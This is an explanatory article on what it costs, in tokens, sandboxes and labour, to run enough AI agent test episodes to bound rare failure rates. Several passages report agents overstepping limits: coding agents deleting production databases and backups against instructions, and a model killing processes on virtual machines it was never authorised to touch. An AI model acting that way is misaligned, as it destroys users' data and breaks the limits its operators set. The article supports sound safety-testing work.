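# What it costs to run enough AI agent episodes to support claims about rare failures

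## What is an agent episode, and why does testing for rare failures need so many?

A language-model agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on other software. A language model writes a command, a program runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Companies use agents to write code, operate web browsers, answer customers and administer servers. Because agents act on other software, their mistakes can destroy things, and the worst mistakes may occur only once in many thousands of tasks. To support a claim that these mistakes occur in, say, "fewer than one task in ten thousand", a developer can run the agent repeatedly on an isolated machine and count them. Measuring such low rates takes a great many runs, and each run costs money, so the claims a developer can support depend in large part on their budget.

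### An agent on a server

Suppose a server's disk is nearly full. The operator asks an agent to free some space and tells it to keep everything in the customer backup directory. The model receives this request as text, along with general instructions and a description of the available tools, and responds with a command that lists the largest files. Because the model cannot run the command itself, a surrounding program, the *scaffold*, executes it, adds the output to the conversation, calls the model again and controls when to stop.

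Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. They found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 software-repair tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another. A failure rate measured in one scaffold therefore can't be assumed to hold in another without further argument.

Testers replace the real server with a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine holding plausible files and fake backups that can be lost without harm. An *episode*, also called a "run", "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete run of the agent on one task, starting in a fresh environment. The environment must be fresh because the agent can't delete backups that were already deleted in an earlier episode. The episode ends when the model declares the task finished or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time,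 steps or *tokens*, the short units of text in which providers count and bill what a model reads and writes. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair faulty systems, an episode ends after an hour or a fixed number of steps. That limit cut off 325 episodes, including 8 in which the agent had already made the repair.

The *failure event* is the specific harmful action whose rate is being measured, and it needs a written rule to settle borderline cases in advance. For the server, the rule might be that a failure occurs when the agent executes a command that deletes or overwrites any file in the backup directory. An attempt blocked by file permissions would not count, because no file is lost, and neither would copying the backups to a second disk, as long as the originals stay. The rule applies whether or not the agent frees the disk space, since an agent can complete that task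 and still destroy the backups, or fail at it without doing any harm. *Incident-Arena* includes both harmful actions and unsuccessful tasks among its 1,948 failures. In 448 of them, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, which is close to a failure event as defined here, while 782 involved a repair that did not last.

Agents have done this sort of damage outside tests. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly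 asked for them. In an earlier case, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a third case, which exposes a gap in the rule above. A user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could not find them under those names, so it substituted three others without asking and killed the processes running there. The user had never mentioned those other machines, let alone told the agent to keep them, so under a rule written around a protected directory this episode would count as harmless. OpenAI's "severity 3" rule catches more failures but takes more judgment to apply. It covers misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

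Once the event is defined, the *failure rate* is the probability that it occurs in one episode drawn from a stated set of tasks and conditions. This rate averages over two kinds of variation. Some tasks are more likely to produce the failure than others, and repeated runs of the same task can also have different outcomes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates these two kinds of variation.

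A failure rate can depend heavily on the stated set of tasks and conditions. OpenAI's system card for the later model GPT-6 Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of test runs without a confirmation policy (instructions on when to ask the user first). *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a personal blog post by Vaughan (2026) that cites OpenAI's cards, gives the same model's rate of destructive behavior in simulated internal use as 0.019%, about 150 times lower. Even if the blog's figure is correct, the two rates need not conflict. The first test was deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, whereas the simulation started from ordinary work by OpenAI's staff. The units also differ, because the simulation graded only the final turn of each coding session, while an episode runs from a fresh start to a stop.

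### Why one clean episode proves little

A language model produces text by drawing each token from a probability distribution, so the same agent can take a different course each time it attempts the same task. A small early difference can change a command, and the command's output then affects everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 episodes and found that repeats of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters each draw, to zero did not remove the randomness. Across ten supposedly deterministic passes through the 500 tasks in one of the two scaffolds, the share that the model Qwen3-32B solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Hardware rounding and the way inference software batches requests are enough to change the course of a run.

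The swings can be much larger on single tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

An episode is *clean* if grading finds no failure event in it. If the failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that deletes the backups once in a thousand episodes has a 99.9% chance of a clean episode and about a 90% chance of a hundred in a row. A tester who sees those hundred clean episodes has little evidence to distinguish it from an agent that never deletes them.

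Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show the effect with single answers instead of whole episodes in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took one answer per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 per request. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single answer was "greedy", built from the most likely token at each step, while the 10,000 were random draws. But the number of affected requests kept rising as the researchers drew more answers, which a change of sampling method alone would not produce.

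### Why very low rates matter

OpenAI describes the rates of severe misbehavior in its GPT-5.6 simulation as low in absolute terms. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, reads the system card's chart as showing a rate of about 0.25% for circumventing restrictions, or one coding task in 400, and objects that this is not low. Whether it counts as low depends largely on how often the agent runs. Somebody who runs an agent twice a week and checks its work may tolerate one failure in 400, but a company that runs it thousands of times a day would have several incidents a day.

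Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives a million queries a day, and fails on each with a probability of one in a million, produces on average one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The same holds for an agent that runs a million episodes a day, and volumes of roughly that order are realistic. AINews, a newsletter, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of the company's internal coding-agent runs in about five months, or more than 100,000 a day. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and many of those were deliberate tests. Genuine incidents of that severity were thus rarer than one in 10,000, so a test of a few hundred episodes would most likely have shown none.

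Even a very large test will probably miss a failure that is rare enough. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replay past conversations through a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the simulation would miss it about nine times in ten. At a million conversations a day, users would encounter it about once every ten days.

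### Measuring success and bounding failure

Most agent testing measures how often the agent succeeds, and a few dozen episodes can be enough for that. If the server agent frees the disk space in 30 of 50 episodes, its success rate is around 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it is good enough to tell a useful agent from a useless one. Successes and failures are both common here, so every episode is informative.

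Detecting a smaller difference in success rate takes more episodes. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Each run is a pass through a 500-task benchmark, so these come to about 4,500 and 18,000 episodes.

Rare failures are harder to measure because nearly every episode is clean, meaning that the failure doesn't occur. If an agent deletes the backups once in 10,000 episodes, a set of 50 episodes will be entirely clean 99.5% of the time, and an agent a hundred times safer will almost always give the same result. A standard error of 7 percentage points was tolerable for measuring success, but it is 700 times the first agent's failure rate. The tester therefore tries to set an upper bound on the rate instead of estimating it, by showing that if the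 rate were above some limit, that many clean episodes in a row would be very improbable. The number of clean episodes needed is inversely proportional to the limit.

A failure rate of zero means little without the number of episodes behind it. GPT-6 Astra's rate of destructive actions in the adversarial workplace tests was 0.0%, but the true rate could be zero or too low for that number of tests to reveal. OpenAI cautions that another zero in the same card, for attacks on planted decoy targets, does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Running more episodes of the same test would help detect rare failures within that test, but it would not show how Astra behaves on other tasks.

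### What a test costs

The cost of a test with n episodes has a simple form:

total cost = fixed cost + n × (model cost + sandbox cost + grading cost)

The tester pays the fixed cost once, to build the imitation server and its tasks, write the failure rule, get the scaffold working, and check that the grading catches what it should. Model cost is the charge for one episode's tokens. Sandbox cost is the charge for the machine the agent acts on. Grading cost is the cost of having a script, a person or a second language model (a *judge model*) read the record to determine whether the failure event occurred.

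Labor has no term of its own because it is part of both the fixed cost and the per-episode cost. Engineers build the test once, but somebody also has to restart broken machines and read the records that the grader flags, and that work grows with n. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fixed part, reporting that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team built shared software for the purpose. Their 21,730 episodes then cost about $40,000 in computing at 2025 prices, or a little under two dollars each, excluding labor. Grading was worth its cost because, with a language model helping to read the logs, the team found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which a success score alone might not reveal.

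The terms in the bracket are averages, since a run that keeps repeating steps can use many more tokens than one that finishes early. The fixed cost may well be most of the bill for a small test, but a test of rare failures needs a large n, so n times the bracket makes up most of it. A claim about a rate ten times lower therefore costs close to ten times as much.

### The example episode

We can put numbers into the formula by assuming a specific episode size for the server agent. A *model call* is one request from the scaffold to the model, and its *context* is all the text the model receives with that request.

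| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Model calls | 100 |
| Context at the first call | 10,000 tokens |
| Text added per call | 1,500 tokens |
| of which the model writes | 500 tokens |
| of which tools return | 1,000 tokens |
| Duration | about one hour |

The scaffold only adds to the context and never shortens or summarizes it, as in both scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. Their agents made about 31 tool calls per episode on average, while Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent run can involve hundreds. An episode of a hundred calls is therefore medium-sized. If it lasts an hour, each call takes 36 seconds on average, including the time the server needs to carry out the command.

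## What do the tokens of one episode cost?

In the example episode, the server agent writes 50,000 tokens over its hundred model calls. At Anthropic's September 2026 list price for Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, that output costs $1. Input is cheaper, at $4 per million tokens, but it makes up most of the bill because the model rereads the same text at every call.

### How the input grows

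A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. If it is to know at the fortieth call which files it listed at the first, the scaffold has to send the entire conversation again, including the instructions, every earlier command and every result. The server agent's first call therefore contains 10,000 tokens, the next 11,500, the one after that 13,000, and the hundredth 158,500. For an episode of T calls that starts with s tokens of context and adds a tokens per call, the total is

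input = T·s + a·T(T − 1)/2

T·s counts the starting text, which the scaffold sends T times. The other term counts the text added during the episode. The scaffold sends text from the first call T − 1 times and text from the next call T − 2 times, and so on. It never sends text from the last call. In the example, the starting text contributes 1 million tokens and the added text 7.425 million, for a total of 8.425 million. Only 158,500 of these tokens are new, and the other 98% are repeats. At $4 per million, the input costs $33.70, and the whole episode costs $34.70.

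*Prompt caching* removes most of this cost. The provider stores the work its hardware has done on a stretch of context. When a later call begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the stored result and charges less for those tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, give OpenAI's price for GPT-5 as $1.25 per million new input tokens and $0.125 per million cached ones, a discount of 90%. With the same discount on Opus 5.5, the example episode costs about $4.90, a seventh of the price without caching:

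| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 158,500 | $4.00 | $0.63 |
| Cached input | 8,266,500 | $0.40 | $3.31 |
| Output | 50,000 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 8,475,000 | | $4.94 |

Some providers, including Anthropic, also charge extra for writing text to the cache, at a rate that depends on how long the cache lasts. This surcharge matters little here because the scaffold writes each token only once. A 25% surcharge on new input would add 16 cents to the cost of the episode, and a 100% surcharge would add 63 cents. The price of cached reads matters far more. If they cost a fifth of the normal input price instead of a tenth, the episode would cost $8.25.

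The cost also depends on how much the model writes. Many models produce *reasoning tokens*, private working written before each command, and providers bill these as output. The example allows 500 output tokens per call, which leaves little room for reasoning. An extra 1,500 reasoning tokens per call would add $3.00 to the episode, even if the scaffold dropped them from the history afterwards. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. A model that used all of them on each of the hundred calls would add $32.

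Caching lowers the price of rereading, but the amount of rereading still grows with roughly the square of the number of calls:

| Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3 million | $9.85 | $1.74 |
| 100 | 8.4 million | $34.70 | $4.94 |
| 200 | 31.9 million | $129.40 | $15.85 |

So an episode twice as long as the example costs about three times as much, and two episodes of 50 calls cost less than one of 100 calls.

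### What breaks a cache

A new call can reuse the stored work only up to the first token that differs from the old call, because a model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. If the scaffold puts the current time at the top of the instructions and updates it at each call, no two calls will begin with the same text, and the tester will pay the full $34.70 for an episode that could have cost $4.90. Reordering the tool descriptions or editing an old message can have the same effect.

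Caches also expire. For Claude models, Bai and colleagues used the price of a cache that lasts five minutes. The server agent makes a call about every 36 seconds, so the cache will survive provided each read renews it. But if one command takes ten minutes, as a large file search might, the next call has to process the whole history again. At the eightieth call this would add about 46 cents, nearly a tenth of the episode's cost, even though the delay adds no tokens.

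Repeats of the same task begin with the same 10,000 tokens, so later episodes can read them from the cache an earlier one wrote. This saves less than four cents per episode, and nearly all the savings from caching come from reuse within an episode.

### Compaction and batch discounts

A scaffold can also limit the rereading by shortening the history. In *context compaction*, the model summarizes the conversation so far, and the scaffold replaces the older messages with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction when the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Repeated compaction keeps the context between a minimum and a maximum length, so the total input grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than the square of that number.

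The server agent would pass 130,000 tokens at its 82nd call. If compaction then cut the context to 20,000 tokens, half of them summary, the last 19 calls would contain about 2.1 million fewer input tokens in total. At the cached price this would save 85 cents, but writing and loading the summary would cost about 30 cents. Without caching, the saving would be more than $8. Compaction therefore saves much less for a tester who already has a working cache, at least in an episode of this length. A very long episode still needs compaction because the history would eventually exceed the model's context window.

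Compaction can also introduce failures of its own into a test of rare failures. The operator told the server agent to keep everything in the customer backup directory, and a summary might leave that instruction out. An agent that loses the instruction at the 82nd call could fail for a reason that doesn't exist in the uncompacted version. Testers therefore can't turn compaction on just to save money. The test should compact the agent's history if the deployed agent does, and not otherwise.

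Providers also sell *batch processing*, a discount on requests that can wait, often for hours. This suits large numbers of independent requests, but the scaffold can't send an episode's second call until it has carried out the command from the first. If each batch took an hour to come back, the server agent would need more than four days for its hundred calls. The cache might also expire between calls. Without caching, the episode would cost $17.35 even at half price, over three times the cached price. A tester could run thousands of episodes side by side and send one call from each in every batch, but this only saves money if the cache lasts from one batch to the next.

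### Where the money goes in real episodes

We can check the arithmetic against a study by Bai and colleagues, who ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. Their scaffold carries the full history forward unchanged. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens made up most of the difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they examined in detail, cached reads were the largest share of both tokens and dollars in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks. Cached reads are also the largest cost in the example episode, at two thirds of the total.

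*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a different balance. Smékal made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark. Output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. New input accounted for another 13.4% of the cost, which leaves about 35% for cached reads. Smékal warns that the split depends on prices and on how often the cache works. But his figures imply that a Kimi K3 output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one, as in the server example, so prices do not explain the difference. Kimi K3 wrote more in proportion to what it reread, with output making up about one token in 37, compared with one in 170 for the server agent.

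Episode length can produce such a difference by itself. Output grows in proportion to the number of calls, while rereading grows with roughly the square. In the server example, cached reads overtake output as the larger cost at the 24th call. Smékal's runs were short and cost about 12 cents on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at the highest. To cut costs, a tester would look first at how much the model writes in short episodes and at the size of the history in long ones. Making fewer calls reduces the cost of both.

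Changing the reasoning setting nearly quintupled the cost of Smékal's runs. Replacing a full task description with a bare statement of the user's goal raised costs by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one of the five tasks. A tester could save money by adjusting settings and wording like these, but most such adjustments would change the agent or the task whose failure rate is being measured. For example, real users often write terse requests, and an agent that receives a detailed specification may be less likely to delete the wrong files.

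### Measured costs per episode

Estimates from a formula depend on the assumed number of calls, so it helps to compare them with what testers have paid. Kapoor and colleagues paid an average of $1.84 per episode at September 2025 prices, but costs varied widely. Running one model through a complete benchmark cost $13 on average for the cheapest benchmark, which tests scientific data analysis, and over $450 for the most expensive, in which agents operate websites. On the website benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold differed, this comparison can't separate their effects. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on this benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

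Much of this variation comes from token prices. Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, but only $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If cached reads cost a tenth of the input price for both models, the server episode would have cost $18.53 with Opus 4.1 and $0.12 with Gemini. In practice, the two models would not take the same number of steps. Bai and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average, and they still used more on tasks that every model solved.

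The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published costs for longer episodes. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes hacking exercises capped at 50 million tokens per episode. The average episode cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, a security company that took part in the study, capped its episodes at 1,000 turns instead. It paid under $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

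These caps apply to every token the model processes, including text it rereads, so an episode that uses 50 million tokens contains much less distinct text than that. The server episode uses 8.475 million tokens by this measure, at an average of 58 cents per million. At that rate, an episode that used the full 50 million would cost about $29, which is well within AISI's range. The server episode is also similar in length to episodes on published benchmarks. According to McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, testers typically allow between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and between 0.5 and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

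McFadyen and colleagues used caps from 5 million to 100 million tokens, not counting those used by judge models. The highest cap was for The Last Ones, a simulated network that an agent attacks in 32 steps. They report no dollar costs for these episodes. At 58 cents per million, 100 million tokens would cost about $58. At $60 for 50 million tokens, the highest rate consistent with AISI's earlier figures, they would cost $120. A lower cap would save money, but it would also prevent researchers from seeing what the agent does late in an episode.

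Token counts may not be comparable across studies. Kapoor and colleagues report 2.5 billion tokens of logged model calls, or about 115,000 per episode. Their total bill was about $40,000, or $16 per million logged tokens. That is more than the input price of even Opus 4.1, and most of their models were far cheaper, so the logged total probably leaves out much of the history re-sent with each call. Multiplying 115,000 tokens by a list price could therefore badly underestimate the cost of an episode.

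### How much episodes vary

Bai and colleagues report that two runs of the same model on the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, the most extreme case among 4,000 combinations of model and task. They also report that, on average across tasks, the most expensive of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

Smékal's data support treating the lower figure as ordinary variation. He repeated each combination of task, wording and reasoning setting 15 times and found a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34, which means that about two thirds of the runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the middle value. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the most expensive of four runs with this spread will typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the average that Bai and colleagues found.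 A factor of 30 would be practically impossible under the same distribution, so the extreme cases must come from tasks where something else happens, such as an agent getting caught in a loop in one run or giving up early in another.

Loops probably account for some of the tokens in expensive runs. Bai and colleagues found that agents in such runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy peaked at intermediate costs, so these runs were not more successful. Agents also tended to use more tokens on tasks that none of them could solve. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on such tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra.

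Costs differ even more between tasks. The most expensive of the 500 tasks used about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest, and the most expensive tasks also varied most from run to run. The distribution of costs therefore has a heavy right tail, with most episodes costing a moderate amount and a few costing many times more.

Such a tail makes it easy to underestimate a budget. Suppose that 98% of the server episodes cost $4.90, while the other 2% loop until they have cost $55, which is about the scale of AISI's most expensive episode. The true average is then $5.90, and 10,000 episodes will cost about $59,000. Suppose the developer plans the test by running a pilot of 20 episodes. There is a 67% chance that none of them loops, in which case the developer will forecast $49,000 and run out of money about five sixths of the way through. If one of the 20 does loop, the forecast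 will be about $74,000, which is too high by a quarter. These forecasts are wrong because the pilot is too small to include the expensive episodes in the right proportion. If the developer knew the true average, it could predict the total for 10,000 episodes with a standard error of only about $700.

Moderate variation in length also raises the average cost, because cost grows faster than the number of calls. If half of the server episodes took 50 calls and half took 150, the average would still be 100 calls, but the average cost would be $5.69 instead of $4.94. A forecast should average the costs of the pilot episodes rather than calculate the cost of an episode of average length.

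Forecasting token use without a pilot works poorly. Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use after inspecting each task. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model underestimated. Human judgments of difficulty also predicted token use only modestly. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

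A single trial run makes the cost of a new task much easier to predict. Smékal built a predictor from four tasks and applied it to the fifth. With no trial run on the new task, its predictions were typically off by 161%. One run costing 11 cents reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs reduced it to 25%. To cover the true cost in 90% of cases, a tester would still have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 after one run and by 1.7 after ten. These results come from only five tasks, most of which Kimi K3 almost always solved, so they are weak evidence about tasks on which agents get stuck. Those tasks would likely need a wider margin.

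### What longer tasks cost

Agents are taking on longer tasks, and a developer will want to test them on the work they actually do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the researchers compare the time that a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it. The comparison covers 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task agents can complete. The researchers found a power law:

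tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

With b = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long requires twice as many tokens, and with b = 0.7 it requires about 1.6 times as many. AISI says that a minute of human work takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. These examples imply much faster growth than the fitted law. From a minute to an hour, tokens rise by a factor of about a thousand, but under the law they would rise by a factor of 60 at most. The exponent is the better guide because it comes from the fit, although AISI notes that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend.

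The server agent's input grows with nearly the square of the number of calls, so b might be expected to be closer to 2. Compaction may be part of the reason it is lower, because it stops the history from growing without limit. Another reason is that AISI recorded only the cheapest successful run of each task by any model. The power law therefore describes a minimum, whereas a tester has to pay for the average across all of one model's episodes, including those in which it loops or fails. The law can hold even though human estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly on SWE-bench Verified, because it covers tasks of very different lengths, while most tasks in that benchmark are of broadly similar size.

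Researchers disagree about whether the cost per hour of human work stays constant as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that it rises. He used a METR chart showing the task length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time for a given level of spending. He then calculated each model's hourly rate by dividing the cost of a task by the time a person would need to do it. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, so a two-hour task cost about $240, roughly 25 times as much as a 45-minute one.

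Ord also found that models capable of longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, and he calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. His chart covers only a few models, and METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models appear to have been estimates, which may have made those models look several times too expensive.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two reasons why an agent's costs might rise. The agent may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes the agent less competitive with people. Redwood expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length over a wide range, then steeply as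 the agent approaches its limit. A better model extends the proportional range. The post suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts illustrate the argument with invented data, so it offers a competing interpretation without measurements.

AISI's exponent gives Redwood some support, because a value of 1 or less means that the minimum number of tokens per hour of human work does not rise with task length. But it does not refute Ord's observation about individual models near their limits. AISI's own hacking results show a similar pattern. The success rate rose by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. A tester therefore needs to know how close the tasks are to the limit of the model under test. If the server agent handles an hour's work comfortably, a two-hour version of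 the task might cost about twice as much per episode. If two hours is close to its limit, the cost could be many times higher, and the tester has to pay for the unsuccessful episodes too.

Falling costs will offset some of this. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached that score in December with about 5 million, for about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI cautions that cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

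A developer who wants to bound the failure rate of a particular model can't take full advantage of this trend, because much of the saving comes from switching to a newer or smaller model, which will have its own failure rate. The developer benefits directly only when the price of the same model falls. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 dropped by 80% after its release, and a cut of that size would bring the cost of the server episode down to about one dollar.

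## What do the sandbox and its preparation cost?

The server agent needs a machine to act on as well as tokens. A small container costs about 11 cents for the hour-long example episode, compared with $4.94 for tokens with caching. Machines cost more than tokens only in special cases, mainly when the agent's task is to train models. The labor of building and repairing the environment and keeping the agents inside it can cost far more than the container.

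### From image to deletion

A sandbox starts from an *image*, a saved copy of an operating system with its software and files. For the server test, an engineer would build an image containing old logs, leftover downloads and a backup directory full of invented customer records. The engineer does this once, and every episode starts from a fresh copy. The disk can be small because it only has to be nearly full. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes 20 gigabytes with each container at no extra charge.

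Eight of the ten providers in *10 AI Code Sandboxes Compared*, by the software vendor Superagent, advertise that a copy starts in less than a second. Google's service can take up to two minutes. AWS starts billing when the machine begins to download the image, so an unnecessarily large image adds a little to the cost of every episode.

The scaffold then *seeds* the sandbox with anything that should differ between episodes, such as file dates, passwords and user accounts. Data that never change belong in the image, where the tester pays for them only once. Providers usually charge for the whole time the episode runs, even when the server is idle because the model is still writing its next command. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* says the company charges by the second for the processors and memory a sandbox has reserved, whether or not it uses them. A few providers charge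 only for the time a processor is busy.

Before deleting the sandbox, the scaffold has to copy out the commands, their output and a list of what remains in the backup directory. The text of the example episode takes up less than a megabyte, so 10,000 records would fit in 10 gigabytes. Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists a price of 4 cents per gigabyte for data leaving its machines, after a free terabyte each month. Storing the records is therefore almost free, although reading them is not. Forgetting to delete a sandbox costs more, since one left running until a 24-hour limit would cost $2.61, about half as much as the episode's tokens.

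### The price of an hour

Prices for larger machines come from Google Cloud's *General-purpose machine type family* and from Modal. Modal also rents GPUs, the processors used to train and run models. A *vCPU* is a virtual processor, typically half a physical core.

| Machine | Provider and date | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small container, 2 vCPUs, 0.5 GB memory | E2B, August 2026 | $0.11 |
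| Full virtual machine, 4 vCPUs, 15 GB memory | Google Cloud, September 2026 | $0.20 |
| One Nvidia A10 GPU | Modal, December 2026 | $0.99 |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU | Modal, December 2026 | $4.29 |

With the container, the example episode costs $5.05. The choice of provider hardly matters at this scale. When Superagent compared ten providers in December 2026, nine charged between 7 and 17 cents an hour for one vCPU with 2 gigabytes of memory. Google Cloud rents a full virtual machine with 2 vCPUs for about 10 cents an hour, slightly less than the container. But a tester who rents plain virtual machines needs software to start, configure and delete them. Kapoor and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch and call the work a significant engineering project.

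Cheaper machines can raise the total cost. AWS offers discounts of up to 70% on spare capacity to customers who can tolerate interruptions. On an 11-cent sandbox, the discount saves at most 8 cents, while an interruption halfway through the server episode wastes $1.74 in tokens. If more than about 4% of episodes are interrupted halfway, the tester loses money by using the discount.

GPU prices vary much more, and in 2026 they rose. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that H100 rental prices had risen 40% by April. In August, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved H100 at $5.19 an hour in the United States. By October the price was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey that the vendor keeps updating. In the same survey, list prices without a reservation ranged from $1.99 to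 $12.29.

### When machines cost more than tokens

The server agent's tokens cost about $5 an hour, and only a machine with at least one top-end GPU would cost as much. Some tests need a GPU. In MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours on one A10 for each. At Modal's price, the GPU costs $23.76 per attempt.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens in one pass through the competitions, or 1.7 million and 200,000 per attempt. At the September 2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5, the tokens for one attempt would cost $10.80 without caching, less than half the cost of the GPU, though a newer model might use more tokens. At o1-preview's own, higher prices, tokens made up about half of the $5,500 that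 Hugging Face estimates for one pass.

RE-Bench, which METR also published in 2024, uses more expensive hardware. Its seven research-engineering tasks each allow 8 hours on one to six H100s. A full-length attempt costs between $34 and $206 at Modal's price. A token cap would do little to reduce this cost, because the agent spends much of the time waiting for models to train.

Tokens can cost more than the machine even when a task needs a GPU. In PaperBench, agents get 12 hours on an A10 GPU to try to reproduce each published paper. That GPU time would cost about $12 at Modal's price, but the model o1 used about $400 worth of tokens per paper, according to Hugging Face.

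The cost difference between containers and GPUs becomes very large in a test of rare failures. Ten thousand episodes of the server task cost about $1,100 in containers. The same number of attempts would cost $238,000 in GPU time on MLE-bench and at least $343,000 on RE-Bench.

### How long a test takes

Ten thousand one-hour episodes would take 417 days if the tester ran them one after another. Running k sandboxes in parallel divides the time by k:

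days = n × hours per episode ÷ (24 × k)

The test takes just over four days with 100 sandboxes and ten hours with 1,000. The rental bill stays the same because providers charge for total running time. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading the episodes over hundreds of virtual machines.

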